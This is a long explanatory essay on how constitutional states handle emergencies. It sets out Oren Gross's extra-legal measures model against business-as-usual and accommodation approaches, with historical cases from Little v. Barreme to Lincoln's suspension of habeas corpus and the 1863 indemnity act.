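# Breaking the law openly in an emergency, or legalizing emergency powers in advance

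## Ordinary law, emergency law and openly breaking the law

Constitutional government requires officials to obey the law, like everyone else. But in a war, rebellion or terrorist attack, an official may come to believe that only an illegal act can prevent a disaster. A state can prepare for this by keeping the prohibition and judging the official afterwards, by having a judge approve the act in advance, or by writing exceptional powers into its constitution and statutes. Philosophers and lawyers have argued about such choices since at least the seventeenth century. The argument revived after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the United States and many other countries adopted new counterterrorism laws.

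After the fall of Fort Sumter in April 1861 opened the American Civil War, President Abraham Lincoln enlarged the armed forces and authorized arrests without court review before Congress met. In a famous passage of his *July 4th Message to Congress* that year, he asked whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted, "and the Government itself go to pieces," to keep that one from being violated. Nearly a third of the states were then resisting federal law. Lincoln suggested that an official who let the government fall to respect a single statute might be breaking the oath of office.

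Lincoln did not rest his case on that argument. In the same message he denied that anyone had broken a law, because the Constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus (a court's power to make a jailer justify a detention or release the prisoner) in a rebellion and does not specify who may suspend it. He was less sure about enlarging the army and navy, steps he had taken "whether strictly legal or not," trusting that Congress would ratify them. If the acts were lawful, nobody had to answer for them, but if they were unlawful, Congress had something to forgive and could have refused.

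### Three families of response

In *Chaos and Rules*, the legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) sorted the possible responses to emergencies into three groups. He focused on violent crises (wars, rebellions and terrorism) and set aside economic crises and natural disasters, although some of the American cases he relied on arose from a strike and a depression.

Gross uses the term "business as usual" for the view that ordinary law applies unchanged in an emergency. On this view, officials may act forcefully, but only with their ordinary powers. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), for example, the US Supreme Court freed an Indiana civilian whom a military commission had convicted. Justice David Davis wrote that the Constitution is a law for rulers and people "equally in war and in peace."

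Supporters of this view defend it for two different reasons. Some believe the constitution already contains every power a government could need, so officials never have a reason to step outside it. Others accept that officials will break the rules in a bad enough crisis but still want to keep the rules rigid. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, whom Gross cites for this "strategy of resistance," argued that refusing to permit even what is inevitable may prevent something less inevitable and more dangerous. An official who risks exposure and prosecution for breaking a flat prohibition will think harder before doing so when the danger is small.

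Gross's main objection is that business as usual is either naive or hypocritical. Governments that face a grave threat do what they think necessary, whatever the law says, and if the public sees this happen often enough, it respects the law less. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the constitution foresees everything, but a weaker one to Schauer, whose argument already assumes that officials will sometimes break the law.

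Accommodation means stretching or adding to the law so that emergency measures count as legal. It comes in three forms:

- Judges can do it by interpretation, leaving the text alone and reading the government's powers more broadly. In *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934) the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota moratorium on mortgages during the Great Depression, despite the Constitution's protection of contracts, on the theory that an emergency creates no new power but may "furnish the occasion for the exercise of power."
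- Legislators can do it by statute, either by amending ordinary law or by passing special emergency acts. In the 1970s a US Senate committee counted at least 470 significant emergency statutes that had no time limit.
- The executive can claim inherent power, arguing that the office already carries whatever authority the crisis demands. Lincoln's measures of 1861 are the usual American example, and later presidents have leaned on the same theory.

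The case for accommodation is that it keeps power inside legal limits and lets a government act early, while mild steps may still be enough. Without lawful emergency powers, a government may hesitate until only extreme steps will work. Gross argues, however, that judges and legislators have a poor record of restraining the executive in a crisis, which makes a crisis the worst time to let anyone rewrite the rules. He also disputes what he calls the assumption of separation, the belief that a state can keep emergency measures apart from ordinary law, aim them only at those who threaten it, and drop them when the danger passes. In his account, the measures tend to stay and to spread into everyday law and practice, a process known as normalization.

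Under both business as usual and accommodation, every response to a crisis must stay within the constitution. Gross drops this requirement in his own proposal, the extra-legal measures model, under which an official facing catastrophe may break the law if he or she does so openly. The law stays as it was, and the public then decides whether to punish the official or approve the act. Thomas Jefferson did something close to this in 1807. After a British warship attacked an American one while Congress was in recess, he bought munitions with money Congress had not appropriated, then told Congress and asked for its approval.

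This kind of approval is called ratification. The public or its representatives accept an unlawful act after the fact, for instance by passing a statute that shields the official, paying the official's damages, or re-electing him. If they could not refuse, the model would collapse into the position that law has no place in a crisis. Gross and Ní Aoláin (2006), in *Models of extra-legality*, distinguish the two positions. They illustrate the latter with Dean Acheson, a former US secretary of state, who wrote of the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 that "the survival of states is not a matter of law." Unlike Acheson, Gross holds that the official has done wrong in the eyes of the law and must say so.

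### Where warrants and emergency powers fit

Two other designs are forms of accommodation, because both legalize the act in advance. They differ in how much they authorize at a time.

The Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz proposed torture warrants, which would require a judge to approve any non-lethal torture of a particular suspect before interrogators begin. In his essay *Tortured Reasoning*, he says the aim is to reduce torture as far as possible and make someone publicly accountable for what remains, because he expects that torture would otherwise go on in secret. Each warrant covers a single case, whereas emergency powers cover a class of situations. A constitution or statute grants these powers in advance, though its drafters can describe the situations only in outline, and leaves somebody to declare that one has arisen. The habeas corpus clause that Lincoln invoked is an example,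 and it led to a dispute because it does not say who may use the power.

A judge considering a warrant can look at the facts of the case, but has to decide quickly and under the pressure of the threat. Legislators writing an emergency statute in quiet times can deliberate, but they know nothing about the crisis it will apply to.

A legal design can approve an act afterwards, as extra-legal ones do. Dershowitz reports in *Warming up to torture* that former president Bill Clinton would let a specialized court issue the torture warrant after the event in extreme cases, as courts already may with national security wiretaps. Dershowitz wanted the warrant first, within minutes if necessary, with a fuller review to follow. Clinton's version resembles ratification in its timing, but it is still accommodation because the court would apply a standing rule under which torture can be lawful. Under Gross's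 model, a public that ratifies an act excuses one person for breaking a rule that still forbids it.

### Prerogative and dirty hands

Much of this debate draws on two older ideas, one about power and one about guilt. The first comes from the English philosopher John Locke, whose *Second Treatise of Government* (around 1690) used the word prerogative for the power to act "for the public good, without the prescription of the law," and sometimes against it. Locke argued that legislatures do not always sit, are too large to move quickly, and cannot foresee every accident. Even a good law can do harm if people follow it rigidly, as when it stops a man from pulling down an innocent neighbour's house to halt a fire. Locke judges the use of prerogative by whether it served the people, and he expects them to acquiesce if they believe it did. If ruler and people disagree, however, there may be "no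 judge on earth" between them, and the people can only appeal to heaven, which in practice means revolt. Gross regards prerogative as a prototype of his own model but finds this last step unsatisfactory. Locke relies on a general consent that the people give silently and in advance, whereas Gross wants an explicit verdict on each act after it happens.

The political theorist Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. It describes an official who does the right thing, judged by its consequences, but is still guilty of a moral wrong. In Walzer's example, a politician who won office by promising to end a colonial war must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. The politician gives the order despite believing that torture is always wrong.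 A utilitarian would say that moral rules only summarize what has usually worked, so no one should feel guilty about departing from one for good reason. Walzer answers that people who override a moral rule usually offer excuses as well as justifications, and an excuse admits a fault, so the rule still stands after the official has overridden it. He is troubled that "no one provides the punishment" when politicians break moral rules for reasons of state, although the state punishes citizens who break the law for moral reasons.

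Whether it matters that a state legalizes a drastic act in advance depends largely on which of these ideas one accepts. If an act that serves the public is simply right, as Locke thought, then legalizing it does little harm beyond the risk that someone will misuse the power. If the act remains wrong even when it is necessary, a statute or warrant that permits it hides a wrong the public ought to see. Gross sides with Walzer and tries to supply the penalty missing from Walzer's account. Borrowing from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, he separates the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any available choice is free of serious wrongdoing, and he leaves the public to decide what consequences the wrongdoing should have. Walzer, however, was writing about moral rules, and doubted that any authority could enforce them against people in office. Gross can call on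 courts and voters, but his model works only if they are willing to punish an official who may just have saved their lives.

### Questions for comparing cases

Arguments at this level of generality do not settle which design works better. Actual cases can help, and eight questions make them comparable.

- Who decides? Under Gross's model the official acts and the public has the last word. A warrant puts a judge in that position, and an emergency power often leaves the decision with the executive that wants to use it.
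- Does the decision come before or after the act? Approval in advance gives the official certainty. Gross wants the official to be uncertain, since doubt about ratification raises the cost of breaking the law.
- On what evidence? In Gross's own illustration the police are absolutely certain that their prisoner planted a bomb, and confident that torture will produce the truth. He concedes in a footnote that critics can contest every element of the story. Walzer's official has only a probability to go on, which is nearer to what officials usually have.
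- How openly does the official act? Jefferson admitted that the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 was "an act beyond the Constitution," but in a private letter, and Gross doubts that this met Jefferson's own standard.
- At what personal price? The possibilities include resignation, prosecution, a civil suit, impeachment and defeat at the next election. They also include no price at all.
- What remedy do the people harmed receive? Forgiving the official and compensating the victim are separate decisions, and Gross notes that ratifying an act of torture need not stop the person tortured from obtaining compensation.
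- What precedent remains? Locke repeated an old saying that the reigns of good princes were the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors claimed as a right what the people had tolerated from better rulers. A court that stretches the law to fit a crisis leaves a ruling for the next government to cite. Extra-legal action leaves the legal rule intact, though officials can still learn from it what the public will forgive.
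- What ends the measure? The Special Powers Act of 1922, which gave the government of Northern Ireland authority close to martial law, was due to last one year. Legislators renewed it annually until 1928, extended it for five years, and then made it permanent. It stayed in force until the British Parliament repealed it in 1973.

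## Oren Gross's model and the early American officers behind it

In December 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, the American frigate *Boston* captured the merchant ship *Flying Fish* near Hispaniola. Congress had banned American trade with French territory, and the frigate's captain, George Little, suspected that the ship was an American trader passing as Danish. Her master had worked for years on American vessels and spoke English like an American. Little sent her into Boston so that a court could confiscate her, but the ship was Danish and her cargo was neutral.

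The seizure would have been unlawful even if Little had guessed correctly. Congress had authorized the president to order the navy to seize only American ships sailing to a French port, but President John Adams's orders also covered ships coming from one. The *Flying Fish* was sailing from the French port of Jérémie, in what is now Haiti, to the Danish island of St. Thomas. The trial judge returned the ship but refused damages because Little had good reason to suspect it. A higher court awarded the owner $8,504, and in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court upheld the award against Little personally.

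Chief Justice John Marshall admitted in his opinion, which Justia publishes in full, that the executive's reading of the statute was "much better calculated to give it effect," since traders could easily evade a ban that applied in only one direction. He also wrote that he had first wanted to excuse Little, because armed forces depend on obedience and the injured owner could have taken his claim to the American government. His colleagues changed his mind, and he concluded that a president's instructions cannot "legalize an act which without those instructions would have been a plain trespass."

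Little then asked Congress for the money, and in January 1807 it passed an act directing the Treasury to cover his "damages, interest and charges" (U.S. Congress, *Private Acts of the Ninth Congress of the United States*). The act contains no statement that the seizure was lawful, and the Court's ruling still bound the next president.

Gross treats this sequence as an early working version of his extra-legal measures model, although it lacks some of the model's elements. Little was following orders from Adams, who paid nothing, and the case gives no indication that Little knew he was breaking the law or that a catastrophe threatened.

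General Andrew Jackson put New Orleans under martial law in the winter of 1814–15, when a British army threatened the city. He won the battle in January but kept martial law in force until official news of peace arrived in mid-March. In those months, as the critic Caleb Crain recounts in *Andrew Jackson's assault on habeas corpus*, Jackson censored a newspaper, jailed a state legislator and a district attorney, defied a writ of habeas corpus, and jailed Dominick Hall, the judge who had issued it. After martial law ended, Hall summoned Jackson to court and fined him $1,000 for contempt.

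Jackson paid the $1,000 himself. He never apologized, and according to *The Hero in Twilight*, from the Historic New Orleans Collection, he declared that in similar circumstances he would "not refrain from a course equally bold." President James Madison declined to ratify Jackson's actions. Jackson's friends began campaigning for a refund only after he had served two terms as president and retired. In February 1844, almost 29 years after he paid, the U.S. Congress returned the money with six percent annual interest, a total of about $2,733 if calculated as simple interest.

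Thomas Jefferson supplied the theory in an August 1803 letter to Senator John Breckinridge about the Louisiana Purchase, which he believed the federal government had no constitutional power to make. He compared himself to a guardian who has invested a child's money without authority. When the child grows up, the guardian must tell him that he acted for the child's good and claims no right to bind him. If the child disowns the bargain, the guardian says, "I must get out of the scrape as I can." Jefferson thought Congress should ratify the purchase, pay for it, and ask the country's forgiveness. But the letter was private, and within a week he was telling Madison, his secretary of state, that "the less we say about constitutional difficulties" the better.

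Jefferson was more open about the munitions he bought in 1807 without an appropriation. He told Congress that waiting for permission "would have lost occasions which might not be retrieved," and asked it to approve what it would have ordered had it been in session. Members of all parties agreed with the principle, so he ran little risk. In 1810, out of office, he wrote more sternly that obeying written law was a high duty, but saving the country was a higher one. The line between a true necessity and a false one might be hard to see, he wrote, and "the good officer is bound to draw it at his own peril."

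### From the cases to a model

Gross builds his model from parts of these episodes. An official breaks the law in an emergency, discloses the act and the reasons for it, and remains liable unless the public or its representatives ratify the act.

Silence therefore gives the official no protection, although it counts as consent in Locke's theory of prerogative. If the public rejects the act, or "decides 'not to decide,'" the official can still face civil and criminal penalties. Jefferson wavered between the two positions. In an 1807 letter to the governor of the Orleans Territory, he wrote that an officer's "motives will be a justification," which is much closer to Locke's view.

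For Locke, answering the "obvious question" of what to do also answers the "tragic question" of whether doing it is still wrong. Gross separates the two questions, so a citizen can believe an official made the best available choice and still vote to punish the official. In Little's case, the Supreme Court said only that the act was unlawful and that the owner deserved compensation. Congress later decided that Little should not bear the cost. Gross thinks the Court also recognized that Little did the right thing, but Marshall made only the weaker claim that the president's orders would have made the trade ban work better.

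Separating the questions should also help judges. If officials may do in an emergency only what the courts say the constitution allows, judges may narrow a right for fear that a broad one will stop the government from responding to the next crisis. Under the extra-legal model, judges can protect the right in full, because an official can still break the law if the danger is great enough. Justice Joseph Story took this view in *The Apollon* (1824). He accepted that a government might need "summary measures" in a sudden emergency and expected the legislature to indemnify the people who took them. But a court could decide only whether someone had broken the law, and if so, the injured party was entitled to redress.

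### Forms of ratification

Congress ratified Little's act narrowly, by paying one man's bill. A legislature can also pass an act of indemnity protecting a whole class of officials, as Congress did in 1863 for those who had carried out Lincoln's arrests. Voters can ratify by re-electing the official, if the unlawful act was a major issue in the campaign. Gross adds that a prosecutor may decline to bring charges, a jury may refuse to convict, and an executive may grant a pardon. Declining to prosecute and granting a pardon fit the theory badly because both are executive powers, which a government can use to forgive its own agents without consulting the public.

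The British Parliament had long indemnified officials by statute. The jurist A. V. Dicey, in his *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), called an act of indemnity "the legalisation of illegality." He believed that in a time of invasion or tumult ministers might have to break the law and trust Parliament to protect them afterwards. He also saw, as Gross would, that doubt about the protection was useful. Officials could not be sure how much an indemnity act would cover, or that Parliament would pass one at all, since it might refuse if the public suspected gross abuses. Dicey thought an act protecting officials who had made unlawful arrests might well leave them liable for cruelty to the prisoners.

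His phrase implies that the unlawful act becomes lawful in the end. For Gross, that depends on the people who ratify it. They can legalize the conduct by constitutional amendment or statute, or they can spare the official and leave the prohibition in place. He rejects the idea that necessity by itself makes an act legal.

Members of Congress argued over this point when they debated Jackson's refund. In a dissenting report to Congress, one member of the Senate committee that considered the bill described it as "only an expression of the legislative will" that the Treasury return the money, with no opinion on Judge Hall or the citizens of New Orleans. A supporter in the House wanted much more. According to the Congressional Globe's record of the debates, he insisted that Jackson "did not violate the Constitution" because extreme necessity had authorized him. The act that passed orders the repayment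 and makes no finding about martial law. Each side could therefore read its own view into the result, and Jackson's supporters had good reason to present the refund as a vindication.

### What the official risks

Gross expects uncertainty about ratification to deter officials from breaking the law too readily. That is a claim about expected cost, and a simple calculation makes it easier to examine. The figures here are illustrative. Suppose an official who breaks the law and fails to win ratification would lose the equivalent of $1 million in damages, legal fees, salary and reputation. Let *p* be the probability of ratification and *L* the loss without it. Then:

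expected personal cost = (1 − *p*) × *L*

| Probability of ratification | Expected personal cost |
|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 |
| 99% | $10,000 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 |

Now suppose the official also fears being blamed for failing to prevent a disaster, and would pay $50,000 to be rid of that risk. An official who considers only personal consequences will obey the law if the probability of ratification is below 95 percent, but break it if the probability is 99 percent. At 99 percent, breaking the law is still cheaper even if the evidence of danger is so thin that the expected blame falls to $20,000. The harm to the victim affects the calculation only through *p* and *L*.

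Ratification does not undo all the harm to the official. Little waited almost three years after the Supreme Court's ruling, and Jackson was an old man when he got his refund. A fuller formula would add a fixed amount for the delay, the worry and the public accusation, which the official suffers whether or not the act is ratified.

The deterrent also depends on whether the public can tell a justified act from a reckless one. If it ratifies justified acts 90 percent of the time and reckless ones 20 percent of the time, an official's expected costs are $100,000 and $800,000, which gives the official good reason to check the evidence. If it ratifies both 90 percent of the time, each costs $100,000 and the official gains nothing personally by checking. Frederick Schauer, in an article on official authority that Gross cites, thought American practice resembled the first pattern. He wrote that Americans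 punish officials lightly or not at all for lawbreaking that turns out to be justified, but punish unjustified lawbreaking more heavily than a bad policy that was legal.

### Who pays in practice

Civil rights suits, the modern counterpart of the action against Little, offer a way to check this. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal narcotics officers personally for violating his constitutional rights. Gross thinks *Bivens* shares the logic of his model, since personal liability deters officers and the government can later decide to reimburse them. Citing the legal scholar Cornelia Pillard's *Taking Fiction Seriously* (1999), he concedes that few of these suits succeed and that reimbursement has become "practically guaranteed." He still counts reimbursement as a kind of ratification.

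Joanna Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, measured the practice using data from 44 of the largest American jurisdictions for the years 2006 to 2011. Police officers contributed money in 0.41 percent of the roughly 9,225 civil rights cases that ended in the plaintiffs' favour. They paid 0.02 percent of the more than $730 million involved, or $200 of every $1 million. Governments paid even for some officers they had disciplined, dismissed or prosecuted.

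Federal officers are in much the same position. James Pfander, Alexander Reinert and Schwartz (2020), in *The Myth of Personal Liability*, examined successful *Bivens* claims against Bureau of Prisons employees. The government held its employees harmless in more than 95 percent of those cases and paid more than 99 percent of the compensation.

These studies concern ordinary policing and prisons, and the outcome might be different for a notorious act in a national emergency. They also measure only money, and an officer can lose a job or spend years as a defendant even when the employer pays. But when a government pays almost automatically, its officers face little of the financial deterrent that Gross hoped for, and the payments are hard to describe as a public verdict because the government is not judging each act on its merits.

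Even in Little's day the deterrent may have been weaker than it looks. Gross writes that Little risked both that a court would rule against him and that Congress would then refuse to help. In *Public Wrongs and Private Bills* (2010), Pfander and Jonathan Hunt collected cases in which officers petitioned Congress before the Civil War, and found that reimbursement was "relatively routine." The government usually ended up bearing the loss from a good-faith mistake. The procedure has since changed. In the early republic, a court first ruled on whether the officer had broken the law, and elected representatives then voted on a bill that named him. Today, Pfander and Hunt observe, courts often avoid the question of legality altogether, and judges control matters that once belonged to Congress.

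They can do so because of qualified immunity. *Qualified Immunity and the Right to Petition* explains that under this doctrine, officials are liable for constitutional violations only if the right was already "clearly established." If it wasn't, a court can dismiss the suit without deciding whether the official violated the Constitution. An emergency is likely to produce acts that no court has ruled on, so the officials Gross most wants to hold accountable are among the best protected.

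The Supreme Court has also narrowed *Bivens* itself, and has approved no new type of claim under it since 1980. In *Ziglar v. Abbasi* (2017) it refused to let non-citizens detained after September 11 sue the former attorney general and other senior officials over the detention policy. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) it told judges to reject a new kind of claim if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to create it. Ordinary damages suits against individual officers, like the trespass suit against Little, are mostly unavailable too, because since 1988 a federal statute has made the United States the defendant when its employees commit such wrongs in the course of their work. An officer in Little's position today would probably not need to ask Congress to cover the damages.

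Presidents have even less to fear from the courts. They have been immune from damages suits over their official acts since *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), and in *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court extended the protection to criminal prosecution. It held, six to three, that a former president has absolute immunity for acts within the core constitutional powers of the office, at least presumptive immunity for all other official acts, and none for private acts. To overcome the presumption, prosecutors must show that the charge would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch.

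Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the threat of prosecution would make presidents too cautious, but Gross wants that caution. The immunity also differs from ratification in every respect he cares about, because the president has it before acting, keeps it without disclosing anything, and never receives a judgment on the particular act. In the formula above, it brings *L* close to zero as far as the courts are concerned. The president still faces impeachment and elections, but removal takes two-thirds of the Senate, and a second-term president cannot run again. Subordinates do not share the immunity, though the president can pardon them for federal crimes.

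### Precedent, secrecy and a frightened public

Justice Louis Brandeis warned in a 1928 dissent that government teaches by example and that "crime is contagious." Critics of extra-legal action have a similar fear. They argue that Parliament can repeal an emergency statute, but officials who have learned that they can break the law and escape punishment will do it again, and citizens may copy them. Gross answers that an official who admits to breaking a rule acknowledges that the rule exists. Bending the law sets a worse example, he argues, because people come to believe that the government can make anything legal when it wants to.

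His best support comes from another dissent, Justice Robert Jackson's in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Jackson did not expect the army to stay within the Constitution in every operation. He noted that an unlawful military order seldom outlasts the emergency, but a judicial opinion approving it does, and its principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use. Justice Sonia Sotomayor used that phrase in her dissent in *Trump v. United States*.

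The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet drew a similar lesson from the case. In *Defending Korematsu?* (2003) he argued that if governments are going to use emergency powers, it is better that they do so outside the constitution. Everyone can then see that the measures are extraordinary, whereas a court that finds them constitutional makes them look normal. Tushnet also described a process of social learning. Americans come to see the excesses of one war as mistakes and avoid repeating them in the next, although officials then make new ones. On this account, admitting that a measure broke the law is useful even if no one is punished, because people learn little from a mistake that a court has upheld.

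Andrew Jackson's refund is awkward evidence for both scholars. Congress debated it for nearly two years, and the historian Matthew Warshauer, whose book Crain reviews, argues that the debates changed the meaning of martial law in American jurisprudence and set a precedent for giving the executive emergency powers. The statute did not legalize martial law, but the argument that necessity had made it lawful still gained support. Gross admits that an extra-legal act may set a political precedent, but replies that it can become a legal precedent only if an informed public takes part in the change. The public did take part in the 1840s, through a long and open debate in Congress, and the executive's emergency powers still grew.

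Another difficulty is that officials may keep quiet. Gross insists on disclosure, but he acknowledges in a footnote that an official willing to override other legal duties could override this one as well. In his own account of the ticking-bomb case, he predicts that police who torture a suspect will either deny it or claim that it was legal. The earlier calculation suggests why. Suppose an official has a 90 percent chance of ratification, so that confessing has an expected cost of $100,000, and being caught hiding the act would cost $1.5 million because the public would punish the cover-up too. Hiding it has a lower expected cost if the chance of exposure is below about 7 percent. If the chance of ratification falls to 50 percent, that threshold rises to a third. So the uncertainty that is meant to discourage officials from breaking the law also gives them more reason to conceal it when they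 do. The model can work only where journalists, courts or colleagues are likely to uncover the act anyway.

A frightened public might also approve whatever the government has done. Gross expects citizens of established democracies to be wary of official lawbreaking, and he points out that they decide on ratification later, without the pressure of the crisis. The official also has to consider the risk that they will judge badly. The delay is an advantage over an emergency statute passed in a panic, but only if the crisis ends. In a long campaign against terrorism, the vote may come while people are still afraid. Gross also argues, in his case against accommodation, that the public and the legislature usually rally behind the executive in an emergency, so his own model depends on their regaining their independence in time to judge the executive's actions.

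The model also doesn't limit what the public may approve, as Gross concedes. He considers barring the public from ratifying violations of some fundamental rights, but finds that inconsistent with a theory that leaves the decision to the people. Following Judge Learned Hand, he says that if the people choose to give up their liberty, no constitution or court will save it. Some critics think this brings him close to Carl Schmitt, who held that no norm applies to chaos, though Gross holds that the norm binds the official throughout.

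Ratification by the majority is least reliable when the victims are outsiders. The owner of the *Flying Fish* was Samuel Goodman, a Prussian by birth who lived on a Danish island and had no vote in any American election. He won damages because the courts ruled on Little's liability before Congress considered whether to forgive him. If a legislature passes an act of indemnity first, it can bar the suit and leave the victim without compensation.

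## Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, 1861 to 1866

On April 19, 1861, a week after the shelling of Fort Sumter began, a secessionist mob in Baltimore attacked Massachusetts soldiers who were changing trains on their way to defend Washington. Four soldiers and twelve civilians died. Marylanders burned railroad bridges and cut telegraph lines, and for about a week the capital had almost no link to the North. Congress was in recess and would not meet until July 4, the date Lincoln had set for its return.

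On April 25, 1861, Lincoln wrote to General Winfield Scott, the head of the army, that if Maryland armed its citizens against the government, Scott could bombard the state's cities if necessary, but could suspend habeas corpus only in "the extremest necessity." Two days later he authorized Scott to suspend it near the military line between Philadelphia and Washington if resistance made this necessary. John Yoo (2009), a law professor with a broad view of presidential power, points out in *Lincoln and Habeas* that neither man published the second order or sent it to the courts or Congress at the time.

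Soldiers arrested John Merryman, a wealthy farmer and militia officer, at two in the morning on May 25 and took him to Fort McHenry, near Baltimore. They suspected that his company had federal weapons and meant to use them against the government. His lawyers went to Roger Taney, the chief justice of the United States, who also sat as a trial judge in Maryland. Taney ordered the fort's commander, General George Cadwalader, to bring Merryman to court. Cadwalader instead sent an aide with a letter that cited Lincoln's authorization and asked for time to get instructions. Taney knew of the authorization only from this letter, according to Bruce Ragsdale (2007) in *Ex parte Merryman and Debates on Civil Liberties During the Civil War*, a history for the Federal Judicial Center. Taney held Cadwalader in contempt, but a guard at the fort turned away the marshal sent to serve the order.

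On May 28 Taney ruled that only Congress can suspend the writ. He pointed out that the Suspension Clause is in Article I, which deals with Congress, and that in England the power had long belonged to Parliament. He also cited Chief Justice John Marshall and Justice Joseph Story, who had both assumed that the decision was for the legislature. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center and Yoo both state that Taney ordered Merryman's release, but Ragsdale finds that he issued no such order. Taney declared that Merryman was entitled to go free, said that a force too strong for him had resisted his power, and had the clerk send the papers to Lincoln.

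Taney also disputed that the arrest had been necessary. The federal prosecutor, judge and marshal all lived within a few miles of Merryman, and nobody in Maryland had resisted a federal court. Later events partly supported him. On July 10 a grand jury indicted Merryman for treason, for helping to burn the railroad bridges, and three days later a judge released him on $40,000 bail. But no jury ever heard his case, or any of the nearly sixty other treason cases that prosecutors brought in Maryland, and nobody was convicted. Taney himself postponed the cases in November 1861, and he was too ill to hold court the following year.

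### What Congress approved in August 1861

In his July message, Lincoln asked Congress for men and money but not for a law about habeas corpus. He left it "entirely to the better judgment of Congress" whether to pass one and what it should contain. The next day his attorney general, Edward Bates, issued an opinion that the president could lawfully suspend the privilege for people arrested in connection with the rebellion. Bates admitted that a president might abuse the power and named impeachment as the remedy.

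A joint resolution that reached the Senate floor on July 10 would have declared six of Lincoln's measures "in all respects legal and valid." They included the secret order of April 27 and a public proclamation of May 10 that covered part of the Florida coast. The American Annual Cyclopaedia prints the resolution in full in *Congress of the United States, 1861*. Edward Baker of Oregon, a friend of Lincoln's, offered to "ratify whatever needs ratification." Anthony Kennedy of Maryland had already protested that his state's civil authorities had been in full control and that he had yet to hear a reason for suspending the writ there. Trusten Polk of Missouri would not vote to say that the president had done right.

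Opponents of the suspension were too few to stop the resolution by themselves. Lyman Trumbull of Illinois, another friend of Lincoln's, objected to it for a different reason, as James Dueholm (2008) recounts in *Lincoln's Suspension of the Writ of Habeas Corpus*. Trumbull feared that if Congress ratified the past orders, people might infer that Lincoln had no authority to issue new ones. He proposed a bill authorizing suspension instead, and neither measure passed. Any scheme of ratification faces a similar difficulty, because asking for forgiveness implies that the official did something wrong, and the official's allies may therefore prefer not to hold a vote.

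In one section of an act of August 6, Congress approved, "legalized and made valid" the president's acts, proclamations and orders since March 4 "respecting the army and navy" and the militia and volunteers. The section gave them the same effect as if Congress had authorized them beforehand. The main purpose of the act, titled *An Act to increase the Pay of the Privates*, was to raise a private soldier's pay to thirteen dollars a month.

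Historians disagree about whether this covered habeas corpus. Joseph Connor (2026), a former prosecutor, writes in *Lincoln's Illegal Arrests* that Congress approved all of Lincoln's wartime actions, "including the suspension." Ragsdale says that Congress took no direct action on habeas corpus that summer. Connor's reading has some support. The April order went to the commanding general, so it can be read as an order respecting the army. A marginal note in the official edition also cites five proclamations, the last of which is the Florida proclamation that suspended the writ, although the editor wrote that note and Congress did not vote on it.

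The failed resolution is better evidence. The act repeats the resolution's closing formula almost word for word, but replaces the list that named both habeas orders with a general phrase about the armed forces. Senators had argued over those orders for weeks, and it would be odd for them to approve the most disputed measure without mentioning it. The act of 1861 therefore clearly ratified the enlargement of the army and navy, but it is doubtful whether it ratified the suspension.

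### The arrests spread

Lincoln continued to act without Congress. In September 1861 the army arrested more than three dozen Maryland legislators and other Confederate sympathizers to prevent a vote on secession. In October the administration extended the generals' authority to suspend the writ as far as Maine. That month a judge in Washington, William Merrick, issued a writ for an under-age soldier. Secretary of State William Seward put an armed guard at Merrick's house and stopped his salary, although the Constitution forbids reducing a federal judge's pay. Robert Faith, who tells the story in *The Perils of Executive Power*, thinks Lincoln at least tacitly approved of Seward's actions.

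On September 24, 1862, Lincoln extended the suspension to the whole country. His proclamation imposed martial law on anyone who discouraged enlistment, resisted the militia draft or was guilty of "any disloyal practice" that helped the rebels. In seventeen months, Lincoln had expanded an order meant to protect one railroad route into a power to hold people in any state for conduct that no criminal statute defined, and Congress had been in session for much of that time.

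Estimates of the arrests vary widely. Yoo reports 864 civilians arrested while Seward's State Department ran the system, which it did until February 1862. For the whole war, he cites figures of about 13,500 from the historian James Randall and about 12,600 from Mark Neely. Ragsdale puts the number above 10,000 and adds that some historians have estimated three times as many.

The totals differ partly because they cover different periods. Most arrests came after the War Department took over, with a peak during the draft of 1862. The records are also incomplete. Local officers usually decided whom to arrest, and a count based on central prison records will miss a man whom a commander held for a week and let go. Historians also have to decide whom to include. Most of the prisoners lived in the border states or the Confederacy, and many had run the blockade or threatened military operations.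 None of these totals gives the number of Northerners the government jailed for their opinions, which was certainly much smaller.

### The Habeas Corpus Act of 1863

Congress passed *An Act relating to Habeas Corpus* on March 3, 1863, 22 months after the first order. The Act did three things that are easily confused.

Under the Habeas Corpus Suspension Act of 1863, the president "is authorized," for the rest of the rebellion, to suspend the writ whenever he judges that public safety requires it. Earlier drafts had "shall be" instead of "is." The historian George Sellery, whose 1907 study Dueholm follows here, concluded that Congress was anxious not to deny that the president already had the power. Members could vote for this wording whether they thought Lincoln had usurped the power or had always held it.

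The act also gave indemnity. Any order made by the president or under his authority became a defence, in every court, to a civil or criminal case over a search, seizure, arrest or imprisonment. A defendant could move his case from a state court to a federal one, and a plaintiff who lost a new suit had to pay double costs. Nobody could sue after two years. Congress used narrower language than it had in 1861, protecting the people who had made the arrests without declaring the arrests legal, although Legal History Blog (2007) describes the act as having "retroactively authorized" them.

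The protection covered orders given "at any time" during the rebellion, including orders that Lincoln had yet to issue and that Congress therefore could not judge on their merits. An officer who made an unlawful arrest under such an order in 1864 was protected before he acted, whereas Captain Little had to petition for help after losing in the Supreme Court. In this respect the act was closer to an emergency power granted in advance than to ratification.

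The last part of the act limited how long the government could hold people without charge. The secretaries of state and war had to give federal judges lists of the civilians they were holding from states where the federal courts still operated. If a grand jury met and finished without indicting a prisoner on the list, the judge had to release him once he swore allegiance to the Union. An officer who refused to obey the order faced at least six months in jail.

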